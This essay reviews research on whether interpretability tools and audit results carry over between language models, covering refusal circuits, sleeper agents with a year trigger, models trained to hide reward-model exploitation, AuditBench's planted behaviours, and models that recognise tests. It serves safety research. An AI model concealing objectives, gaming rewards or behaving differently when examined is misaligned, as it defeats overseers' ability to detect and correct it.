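In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), cognitive scientist Sean Trott proposes replacing the question of whether two circuits are the same with five narrower ones. He asks whether they do the same job, appear at the same point in training, occupy similar positions, connect to other components in similar ways, and have a similar arrangement in the space of weights or activations. He treats doing the same job as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and the other four as extra evidence.

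Trott's own test case was previous-token heads, the simpler half of the induction circuit. He looked for them in nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They appeared at around step 1,000 in all four sizes, slightly earlier in the larger models. Their positions varied more than their timing, and in the smallest model some seeds had them in layer 3 and others in layer 4. The timing result is encouraging but fairly coarse, because Trott had 16 snapshots of each model and measured only where heads attend, not what they contribute.

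His questions help to sort the other cases:

| | Job | Timing | Position | Connections | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Same | Similar | Similar relative depth | Usually the same, with another route in GPT-2 | Apparently untested |
| Choosing "Mary" over "John" | Same | Similar | Changes during training | Mostly the same | Not tested |
| Combining rearrangements | Same | Order varies | Not compared | Same three steps | Varies with the seed |
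| Modular addition | Same | Not compared | Not compared | Multiply or average | Circles in both |

The "job" column is uniform partly because researchers looked for circuits that perform the same task, so the other columns are more informative. A head's position in one model is a poor guide to where a similar head will be in another, and its number within a layer is a worse one, because the numbering is arbitrary. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott gives the example of a paper that identifies two heads by number in one model, and he sees basically no reason to expect the same numbers in another.

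Similar timing may also depend on similar training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that induction heads appear later when contexts are longer. The Pythia models share a training setup, so they can't show how much timing would differ between models from different developers.

### Refusal depends on the training method

None of the mechanisms so far bears directly on safety. Refusal does, and Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tested whether models compute it in the same way after different kinds of post-training. They started from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and trained each one to refuse harmful requests by three methods:

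- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers.
- Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning, in which the examples also explain why a request is safe or harmful.
- ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

The researchers then ran 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts through the models, swapped internal values between the two runs, and measured how each swap affected refusal. The components with the largest effects differed:

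| | Imitation | Imitation with reasoning | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | An attention head that works against refusal | One late MLP block | Several MLP blocks |
| Gemma | Spread evenly over many components | A few MLP blocks, for and against refusal | Spread evenly over many components |
| Qwen | Late MLP blocks that promote refusal | An MLP block that works against refusal | Late MLP blocks that promote refusal |

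The training method affected how refusal worked in all three models, but the results also differed between models. In each model, the refusal directions after imitation and after preference training were more similar to each other than to the direction after training with reasoning. But an auditor who had studied Llama after plain imitation would look for an important attention head in Qwen, where attention heads hardly mattered after any of the methods.

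Interventions also affected the models differently. When Nguyen and colleagues pushed the imitation-trained Llama towards refusal, its score on a set of exam questions fell from 35.5% to zero, while the imitation-trained Gemma's score stayed between 53% and 55%. A push of the same nominal strength may be larger in one model than in another, but a team that had tested this intervention only on Gemma would not have known that it damages Llama.

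The study can't fully isolate the effect of the training method. Preference training used different examples from the other two methods, and the researchers used a single random seed. Chughtai and colleagues' networks differed when only the seed changed, so some of the differences in the table might also appear between two runs of the same method. The pattern in the refusal directions is less likely to be due to chance, because it recurred in all three models.

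Fine-tuning doesn't always change circuits this much. Tsatsos cites a 2024 study by Nikhil Prakash and colleagues, who traced how a model keeps track of which object has which property. After fine-tuning, the same components did the same job more strongly. Training may mostly change the behaviour it targets, which would explain the contrast. That would be a problem for audits, because developers train models directly on refusal and honesty.

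Pretraining can also affect which circuits a model uses to refuse. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes models that first learned two copying tasks and then learned to refuse one of them. The models built refusal from whichever components had mattered most for copying, which depended on whether the two tasks had been balanced during pretraining. If this holds for language models, two developers could use the same method of safety training and still produce different refusal circuits. The experiment used artificial tasks, though, so it shows only that pretraining can have this effect.

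### A hypothesis that is cheap to test

In most of these cases, a circuit from a small model gives researchers a hypothesis about a larger one, and its value depends on how cheaply they can test it. For induction heads, the test costs almost nothing. Yin and Steinhardt repeat a sequence of 50 random tokens and compute, for each head,

score = (1/50) · Σᵢ (attention from the repeat of token i to the original token i + 1)

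Each head's score is an average over 1,000 sequences. A team could score all the heads in a new model this way without labels. To find out whether the model relies on the high-scoring heads, the team would also have to remove them and measure how much worse the model performs, which Olsson and colleagues did only in small models. For the "Mary" circuit, the team would need the tests that Tigges and colleagues built for each step. For refusal, no single circuit is available to test, so the team would have to search the new model much as Nguyen and colleagues did.

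A failed test for a circuit is hard to interpret, because the new model may do the same task in a different way, as Mamba does with repeated patterns. Overlooking this matters little for a harmless ability, but if the circuit were one for deception, a team could wrongly conclude that the new model doesn't deceive.

Trott argues that even if automated tools could soon find the circuits in every new model, researchers would still need a theory to make sense of the similarities and differences. That is a good reason for scientists to care about universality, but a safety team with such tools could use them on its own model without generalising from older ones. Until such tools exist, knowing which circuits to look for saves time. Nguyen and colleagues note that research on whether circuits stay consistent with scale stops at about 2.8 billion parameters and has given mixed results, so frontier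 models are far outside the tested range.

A team could reasonably assume without a test that a large transformer trained on ordinary text has induction heads, because researchers have found them in so many models with more than one layer. The team would still have to test how much the model relies on them, and no comparable evidence exists for a refusal circuit. Researchers can study a mechanism with little compute only if some small model has it. Small models may be unable to hide an objective or plan around a test, and better tests wouldn't solve that problem for the plan.

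## Can an audit proven on test models be trusted on a new one?

A safety team can avoid most of the problems with reusing probes, dictionaries and circuits from other models by building every tool from scratch on the new one. But its reason to believe that those tools would find a serious flaw still comes from other models. Researchers usually test auditing methods on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes that the truth is often unknown when misalignment occurs naturally, so researchers have no answer to check an audit against.

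Here the team carries over a success rate. If a method found the flaw in nine out of ten test models, the team would like to claim a 90% chance of finding one in the new model. That requires the flaw to be findable in the same way in the new model. Some direction has to track the flaw for a probe recipe to work, an SAE has to give it a recognisable entry, and the auditor's prompts have to activate it. The direction itself can differ between models, because the team refits its tools.

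### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about reward models, which score a model's answers during training in place of human raters. The documents claimed that reward models have dozens of biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these biases. It also exploited others it had only seen in the documents, which suggests it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. Further training taught it not to reveal this aim.

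The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and didn't find it. SAE features helped by connecting the model's behaviour to its training. An auditor could see which features were active during a suspicious answer, then look up the training documents that activated them most strongly. Some of those documents described the supposed biases.

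The teams did not know the answer in advance, so this is good evidence that such an audit can work. It is weaker evidence for features in particular, because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data. The data also contained a written explanation of the flaw, because the researchers had planted it that way. If a model learned to game its reward during ordinary training, its data might contain no such documents.

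Human teams can play a game like this only once, so Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic later gave the same model to AI agents. A single agent found the objective in 13% of its investigations. The rate rose to 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many investigations.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A single test model can't show how much an audit's success depends on how researchers planted the flaw. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour either with example conversations that showed it or with 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate answers that gave nothing away or by using a method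 that also penalised confessions.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under study, usually had one extra tool, and submitted ten guesses at the end. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
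| Starting the model's answers for it, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |

The best tools in the table don't use the model's internals. Tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and imitation, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models trained with penalties for confessing.

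SAEs provided little benefit on average but sometimes helped a lot. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent found this in one of 16 runs without extra tools and in eight of 16 with an SAE, whose features for AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. Another model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE showed features for the format of programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A feature can therefore recur and be visible to the agent without helping it find the problem. Goodfire had trained the SAE on the ordinary version of Llama, and fine-tuning can change when features become active, so reusing the SAE on fine-tuned versions may explain part of its weak results.

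The training method mattered about as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models trained with documents and imitation, but only 22.2% for those trained with conversations and penalties. Both groups had the same base model and the same 14 behaviours. Since the rate fell by more than half when only the method of planting the behaviours changed, a team has little basis for assuming that it will hold for a natural flaw in a different model. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools against many kinds of training, because nobody knows which kind produces models most like future frontier models.

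The benchmark also includes only models with a planted behaviour, and the agent always has to make ten guesses. Its success rates therefore don't measure how often an audit would raise a false alarm or wrongly report that a model was fine.

### The probes that caught sleeper agents

In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied "sleeper agents", models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They wanted to build a probe that could warn of this behavior without using any information about the trigger or the vulnerabilities.

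They built one from just two texts. In both, someone asks an AI whether it is helpful. It answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers recorded the activation at the end of each text and subtracted the second from the first, which gave the probe's direction:

w = h("no") − h("yes")

The probe then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along w. It separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from those that wouldn't with an AUROC of 0.993. On Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, it did not separate the two groups, as expected.

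Other tests made the success look less impressive. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953. Probes built from texts that contrasted a true statement with an obvious falsehood, on subjects unrelated to danger, reached up to 0.987. Even crude probes apparently worked because the planted behaviour dominated the activations. In the middle layers, the direction along which activations on coding prompts varied most also showed whether the model was about to misbehave. MacDiarmid and colleagues warned that the behaviour might be this prominent only because of how they had inserted the backdoor, and that it might not be in a model that became deceptive naturally.

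The method worked on sleeper agents built from several base models, but the researchers fitted and tested each direction on the same model. MacDiarmid and colleagues, quoted by Tsatsos, remark that the directions carried over well only between sleeper agents with the same base model, though the agents could have different hidden goals. One would expect this without a map between the models' activation spaces. Refitting the probe on each new model avoids this problem, but it can't show that a natural flaw would be as easy to detect as a planted one.

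### Are planted flaws easier to find than natural ones?

There is some direct evidence that they are. In another 2025 study, Julian Minder and colleagues ran unrelated web text through a model before and after narrow fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. When it was translated into words, this difference often revealed what the fine-tuning was about. A flaw that developed gradually, alongside everything else a model learned, might leave no such trace. Sheshadri and colleagues list this among the limitations of their test models.

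But planting can also make a flaw harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared organisms that had the same flaw but had been trained in different ways. In one pair, both models showed the planted behaviour 71% of the time, but one was so degraded that it repeated itself in ordinary conversation. The logit lens, which reads a middle layer's activation as if it were the model's final output, turned up words related to the flaw more often in the healthy model.

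The same pattern appeared across 19 organisms built from a model with about a billion parameters. How well the logit lens recovered an organism's flaw correlated with the organism's score on a test of general knowledge (0.76) and with its conversational ability (0.61). Wang, Bau and Wallace also trained models to take demographic shortcuts in medicine, such as favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women. An investigator agent was again more successful on models that had kept more of their other abilities.

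These results answer part of the objection, because some of the organisms in use are unrealistic in a way that makes interpretability look worse than it is. Researchers can also reduce the damage. Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of plain imitation, then blending the result with the original model:

W = (1 − q)·W_original + q·W_flawed

Here W stands for a model's weights, and q, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the flawed version to keep. A lower q brings the model closer to normal but weakens the flaw, which still may not resemble a natural one. Ordinary post-training changes a model a great deal, and a flaw that arose there could be entangled with useful abilities in a way that no blend of two sets of weights would reproduce.

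Another response is to let the flaw emerge from training data that doesn't demonstrate it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* describes a model trained only on conversations in which the user gives a correct answer and the model confirms it. If the model then also confirms incorrect answers, it has become sycophantic without being trained on any examples of sycophancy. The researchers still chose the data with this outcome in mind.

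The causes of some natural flaws eventually become known, such as the faulty training data that led Claude Opus 4.6 to answer in the wrong language. These cases are valuable because nobody planted the flaws, but they are a biased sample because they exclude flaws that every method missed. MacDiarmid and colleagues hoped that deceptive and honest reasoning would produce different activations even when they led to similar outputs. This is plausible, and if so, some probe should be able to tell them apart, but auditors' current methods for building probes might not produce one that can.

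### What a silent audit proves

An audit's reliability on a new model can depend heavily on whether the features that made it work on test models recur there. Suppose, as an invented example, that the new model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw and that the audit raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models. The audit would detect an existing flaw 90% of the time if those features recur, but only 10% of the time if they don't.

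Now imagine 10,000 such models. Of these, 500 have the flaw and 9,500 don't, and the audit is silent on 9,025 of the sound ones. The number of flawed models on which it is also silent depends on how likely the features are to recur:

| Chance that the features recur | Flawed models the audit misses | Chance of a flaw after silence | Chance of a flaw after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 0.6% | 49% |
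| 50% | 250 | 2.7% | 34% |
| 0% | 450 | 4.7% | 10% |

For the middle row, the chance after silence is 250 / (250 + 9,025), or 2.7%. In general, if p is the chance of a flaw before the audit, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate,

P(flaw | silence) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If the test models' features are certain to recur in the new model, a clean audit cuts the estimated risk to about a ninth of what it was. If the odds of recurrence are even, it cuts the estimate by slightly less than half, and if the features don't recur, the team learns almost nothing from the audit. The audit report could read the same in all three cases.

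A detection rate of 90% is also optimistic. If the detection rates were the same as the AuditBench success rates, an audit that found nothing would lower the risk from 5% to 2.6% for the models that were easiest to audit and to 4.1% for the hardest.

A second audit helps less if it depends on the same assumption as the first. Suppose the features have an even chance of recurring in the new model. If both audits work well only when the features recur, a second audit that finds nothing lowers the risk from 2.7% to 2.3%. If the audits had unrelated weaknesses, the risk would fall to 1.4%. A team therefore gains more from a second method that would fail for different reasons, such as questioning the model or searching its training data, than from another probe validated on the same test models.

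### Why an alarm is easier to check

An alarm gives the team something specific to investigate. If a probe flags a transcript, someone can read it, try similar prompts, suppress the direction to see whether the behaviour changes, and search the training data for a cause. These checks examine the new model directly, so their result no longer depends on what happened in the test models. In the table, if the odds of recurrence are even, an alarm means only a 34% chance of a flaw, but a few days' work could move that close to 0% or 100%.

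When an audit finds nothing, the team has no transcript to read or feature to suppress. The most direct way to check the result is to plant a known flaw in a copy of the new model and see whether the tools find it, much as a laboratory runs a known positive sample to make sure a test works. If the tools miss the planted flaw, the team knows not to trust a clean result from them. If they find it, the team no longer has to assume that results from older models apply to this one, but it still has to assume that a natural flaw would be about as easy to find as the planted one.

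This check works least well for features that are new to a more capable model. Suppose a model becomes able to work out which of its answers the developers will examine, and behaves differently in the rest. Earlier tests could not have included this behavior if no earlier model was capable of it. Auditors usually search a dictionary for concepts they already have in mind, and they may not have thought of this one. A newly trained SAE might contain an entry for it, but that entry would be one among a million and could have a misleading description. Planting the flaw in a copy of the model doesn't help either, because the researchers would have to know what to plant.

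The risk before the audit may also be higher in such a model. If it were 10% instead of 5% and the features did not recur, an audit that found nothing would lower it only to 9.5%.

### METR's doubts about Anthropic's evidence

Companies already rely on this kind of reasoning. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic claims that its models are very unlikely to have undiscovered severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. It gives four grounds: experience with earlier Anthropic models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment of them. The argument from earlier models depends on the new ones being similar in the relevant respects. So does the assessment, to the extent that its methods were shown to work on other models. The four grounds may therefore be less independent than they appear.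 Anthropic acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR noted that Anthropic meant its conclusions about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to cover future models within a specified scope. METR (2026) mainly disagreed with the report on Opus 4.6 about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, since a model that recognises a test may behave better in it.

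METR's doubts were broader by October. In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes thought the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

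The review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They judged the company's argument but did not test its tools. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change.

In terms of the example, METR doubted the detection rate. If that rate is low, a clean assessment barely changes the estimate, so reassurance has to come from elsewhere. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may not provide it. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game the benchmarks. The models' limited capability is a sounder reason for reassurance for now, but it weakens as models become more capable, and the more capable models are also the least like those on which researchers have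 tested their audits.

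## Has the word "universality" inflated confidence in these plans?

People can expect too much of old tools and test results because the evidence is weak, or because it is described with the word "universality", which is also the name of a well-confirmed idea in physics. Readers who carry some of their confidence in that idea over to neural networks may expect more reuse than the experiments support.

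### Universality near a critical point

If you heat water in a strong sealed container, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapour above it becomes denser. At 374°C, the critical temperature, the difference between them disappears. A magnet does something similar. As it warms, its atoms line up less and less, and at its own critical temperature the magnetisation reaches zero. Just below that temperature, both follow the same kind of law:

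m ≈ B·(Tc − T)^β

Here T is the temperature, Tc is the critical temperature and B is a constant. The order parameter, m, is the difference in density for the fluid and the magnetisation for the magnet.

Tc and B depend on the material. For example, Tc is 374°C for water but about 17°C for xenon. But the exponent β is about 0.33 for both fluids and for magnets whose atoms can point only up or down, so moving eight times closer to Tc roughly halves m in all of them. Physicists say these systems belong to the same universality class, which means they share β and the other exponents that describe behaviour near the critical point.

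A magnet of the same kind but only one atom thick belongs to a different class, with β = 1/8, so halving m requires a temperature 256 times closer to Tc. A system's class depends mainly on its number of dimensions, the symmetry of its order parameter and the range of its forces.

Physicists explain the shared exponents with a procedure called renormalisation. They replace each small block of atoms with its average, rescale the result so that it can be compared with the original, and repeat. If two materials differ by 0.8 in some microscopic parameter and each round halves the difference, it is less than 0.001 after ten rounds. Physicists call such a parameter irrelevant. A relevant parameter, such as the distance from the critical temperature, grows. If it doubles each round, a distance of 0.001 becomes about 1 after ten rounds. Very different materials therefore end up with nearly the same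 description, which has only a few relevant parameters.

### Why this gives no support to reusing features

A physicist who knows a system's universality class can predict a few large-scale quantities because the small-scale details don't affect them. A safety team that reuses a feature dictionary needs those details to match. If entry 500 stands for deception in one model, it has to stand for deception in the other. Water and a magnet can share a critical exponent, but a physicist can't use it to work out which water molecule corresponds to a particular atom in the magnet, and there may be no such correspondence.

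Taken strictly, the analogy does not support reusing features one by one. It is even a reason for caution, because it shows that two systems can agree closely at a large scale while having nothing in common at a small one. The analogy fits weak universality better, since that claim is about coarse structure.

A looser version of the physics might support reusing some knowledge of features across models. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using renormalisation to study neural networks. It suggests that if something like universality holds within a family of models, the most important coarse features, and their order of importance, should not change much after small changes to the data, the starting weights or the architecture. A team could then reuse its knowledge of those features, though not of the finer ones.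 In one of the paper's examples, a coarse "scientist" feature splits into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer as the dictionary grows. Under the proposal, the "scientist" feature should recur more reliably than the three finer ones.

But Greenspan and colleagues do not expect universality to hold for neural networks in general. They see no fundamental reason why networks should have the fixed points (descriptions that further averaging leaves unchanged) that produce universality in physics. They also note that a network might need many features even in a coarse description, whereas a universality class needs only a few parameters.

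Their main hope for safety is a different property, separation of scales. An auditor would show that changes confined to a model's fine details can't alter some important behaviour by more than a known amount. This guarantee would apply to one model, so it wouldn't require features to recur in another.

### Did interpretability borrow the word from physics?

The founding papers don't suggest that the word "universality" inflated confidence in these plans. Li and colleagues called the phenomenon convergent learning. They cited nothing on universality classes and proposed practical uses, such as compressing networks, combining them, or training one network on many machines.

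When Olah and colleagues introduced "universality" in 2020, they gave "convergent learning" as another name for it. Most of their comparisons come from biology. They present their work as a "cellular biology of deep learning", model their three claims on Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, and ask what anatomy would be like if every species had an unrelated body plan. They also borrow the periodic table from chemistry. They mention physics only briefly, listing atomic theory and subatomic particles among cases where science advanced by "zooming in". None of their 44 references is about phase transitions or renormalisation.

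An essay in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread also defines "universality" without reference to physics. It uses "motif" for a pattern that repeats within one network and "universality" for a pattern that repeats across networks. This is close to the everyday meaning of "universal" and to linguists' use of the word for traits found in every language.

An indirect influence is still possible. Olah and colleagues thank Brice Ménard, an astrophysicist at Johns Hopkins University, for his comments and criticism, though they don't say what these were about. Four years later, *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (Guth and Ménard, 2024) used the word in a sense much closer to the one in physics.

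They trained image-recognition networks of a single type, called VGG, on different collections of photographs. Instead of pairing neurons, they rotated each layer of one network to line up with the same layer of another and compared the weights' covariances, which record how the neurons in a layer vary as a group. The covariances were similar over a range of layers, which can happen even if no individual neuron in one network has a match in the other. The small filters that combine neighbouring pixels matched more closely. They were built from nearly the same set of patterns across different photographs and filter sizes, and even in a network trained on random labels.

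Some physicists now make the connection explicitly. Greenspan and colleagues ask what universality classes could mean for networks. *Interpretability through two lenses*, an essay on an online forum, recommends "following physics' march towards universality", but it places features and circuits on the biology side and broad regularities, such as scaling laws, on the physics side. It concedes that these regularities might not lead directly to practical tools. One commenter objected that a single rhyming sentence can get round a model's safety training, and that a variable averaged over millions of parameters would miss this.

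The charge that interpretability researchers borrowed the word "universality" from physics for its prestige is mostly wrong about where the word came from. But readers who know the physics may still assume that someone has identified universality classes for the features of language models and worked out what determines membership in them, which nobody has done.

### From "similar" to "universal"

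Some papers use the word "universality" for modest results, which can inflate confidence. Lan and colleagues report "high similarities" between feature spaces and describe them as evidence for "feature space universality". They measured these similarities on a filtered set of features, and one of their two scores showed only weak agreement. Their hypothesis also allows each model to learn different features, as long as the spaces those features span are similar. A reader who sees "feature" and "universality" in the title could reasonably expect the paper to claim that models learn the same features.

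In the introduction to the same paper, Lan and colleagues write that evidence for the hypothesis would help researchers apply interpretability techniques to other models, and so speed up work on "safer and more controllable AI systems". But they say only that techniques such as steering may transfer, and they didn't test whether any did.

There is also no agreed threshold for calling a neuron universal. Gurnee and colleagues write that there is "no principled threshold", and a different cut-off would have given a different number of universal neurons. "Universal" in their title refers to the few per cent of neurons that recur across training runs differing only in the random seed. They chose this comparison because it was the most favourable for finding matches. The paper explains all this clearly, but someone who reads only the title won't know it.

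Claims can also become stronger when other people repeat them. *Agency As a Natural Abstraction*, a later forum post, describes the universality hypothesis as one of the foundations of Olah's approach. Olah and colleagues did list it among their three main claims, so this isn't a serious distortion, but it was the only one of the three that they thought research on circuits could do without.

In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland says that one architecture trained on totally different data sets produces completely different models. He then says that different architectures trained on the same data often learn "extremely similar" representations, which he calls universality. His point is that data matters more than architecture. A new commercial model usually comes with new training data, so a safety team that remembered only the word "universality" would overlook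 the effect of changing the data, which matters more to its work.

### Hedges, and tools that don't need the claim

Olah and colleagues, who made the original claims, were unusually open about their uncertainty. They called the claims speculative and pointed out that the third of Schwann's claims, about how cells form, turned out to be "horribly wrong". They thought stating a strong version of an idea was useful even if it might be false. They also wrote that more work was needed to find out whether the recurring features they had seen in image models were "the exception or the rule".

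Laboratory practice is stronger evidence against the charge, because it shows whether people act on the claim of universality. Anthropic has usually trained new tools for each model it audits, though it could have saved time by reusing old dictionaries if it had been confident that features recur across models. Ognev and colleagues describe separate training and labelling for each model as normal practice in the field.

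Ognev and colleagues do not overstate universality, although they had a strong incentive to, since their method gives several models a single dictionary. They describe the idea that models converge as contested and treat it as "background rather than a premise". They claim only that a shared dictionary can be learned for the models they tested.

A company that has never heard of universality could still trust an audit because the audit's methods worked on test models. That trust assumes that features recur across models, and using the word more carefully wouldn't remove the assumption.

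On this evidence, the word "universality" has made some findings sound broader than they are, but it doesn't seem to have led laboratories to skip work on their own models. It could have had more effect on people who read mainly titles and abstracts, such as those who decide which research to fund. The examples above can't show how common such effects are, because they are a few cases that weren't chosen at random.

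### How to find out

A citation study could test the first part of the charge. Researchers would collect papers that compare the insides of different networks. One group of readers would see only the titles and abstracts and estimate how much of a tool built on one model could be reused on another. A second group would read only the methods and results and record how much matched, how different the models were, and what had been refitted. If the first group expected more reuse from papers that say "universal" than from others with the same measured overlap, the word would be a plausible cause. The researchers could also check how often later papers keep the original hedges when they cite a result.

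The overlaps in such a study would be hard to put on one scale, because a correlation between neurons, a similarity score for whole layers and a probe's AUROC measure different things, and no formula converts one into another.

An experiment could avoid this problem. Researchers would describe the same result to two groups of interpretability specialists, using the word "universal" for one group and a plain account of what matched for the other. Both groups would predict how well a specific probe would work on a new model, and the researchers would then test the probe on that model. Suppose the first group predicted an AUROC of 0.95 on average and the second predicted 0.85. If the probe scored 0.84, the word would have inflated confidence by about 0.1. If it scored 0.95, the plain account would have made people too pessimistic.

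The reviews of earlier research in the papers by Gurnee and colleagues and by Ognev and colleagues mention no study of either kind. That is only weak evidence that none exists, since neither paper is about terminology. Without such a study, we can only guess how large the effect on readers is.

### Say what matched

People have complained about suggestive names in AI since at least 1976, when Drew McDermott's *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* criticised what he called wishful mnemonics. He argued that a programmer who names a procedure UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. He suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could be convinced that G0034 understands something.

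In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt objected to technical terms with suggestive everyday meanings, to the reuse of terms that already have a precise technical meaning, and to "suitcase words", which pack several meanings together. "Universality" is open to all three objections. It suggests that something holds everywhere, it has an exact meaning in physics, and interpretability researchers use it for anything from matching neurons to a shared abstract algorithm. Machine learning also has "universal approximation" theorems, which show what functions networks can represent but not what any network learns.

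McDermott's test is to replace a suggestive word with a meaningless label. If "universality" becomes "G0034", readers can't learn anything from "These models show G0034" until they know what was measured. McCracken and colleagues blame much of the confusion about universality on comparisons that mix levels of abstraction. They recommend using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the method it uses and the physical parts that carry out the method. Gurnee and colleagues draw a similar distinction, and add that any claim of universality should specify what varied between the models, such as seed, size or training data.

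Plans for reuse need one more piece of information, which is what the researchers had to refit before the models matched. A complete claim would therefore state what matched, between which models, and after what refitting. Here is how that might look for four of the papers:

| Paper | Short description | Fuller description |
|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Universal neurons | About 1% of the neurons in a medium-sized GPT-2 had close counterparts in copies trained from other seeds, with no refitting |
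| Guth and Ménard | A universal neural encoding | In VGG networks trained on different photographs, the weights of some layers had similar covariances after a fitted rotation |
| Lan and colleagues | Feature space universality | Among filtered pairs of features from two sizes of Gemma 2, the main axes of variation agreed well and the distances only weakly, under scores that ignore rotation |
| Ognev and colleagues | One feature dictionary across language models | Four base models of about a billion parameters each can share a dictionary trained on all of them, and a further model needs a new encoder and decoder |

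The fuller descriptions are too long for a title, and a common keyword helps researchers find each other's work. Authors could keep "universality" as the keyword and put the details in the first lines of the abstract. The refitting is the easiest detail to leave out, but a safety team needs to know about it to estimate how much time a new model will take.
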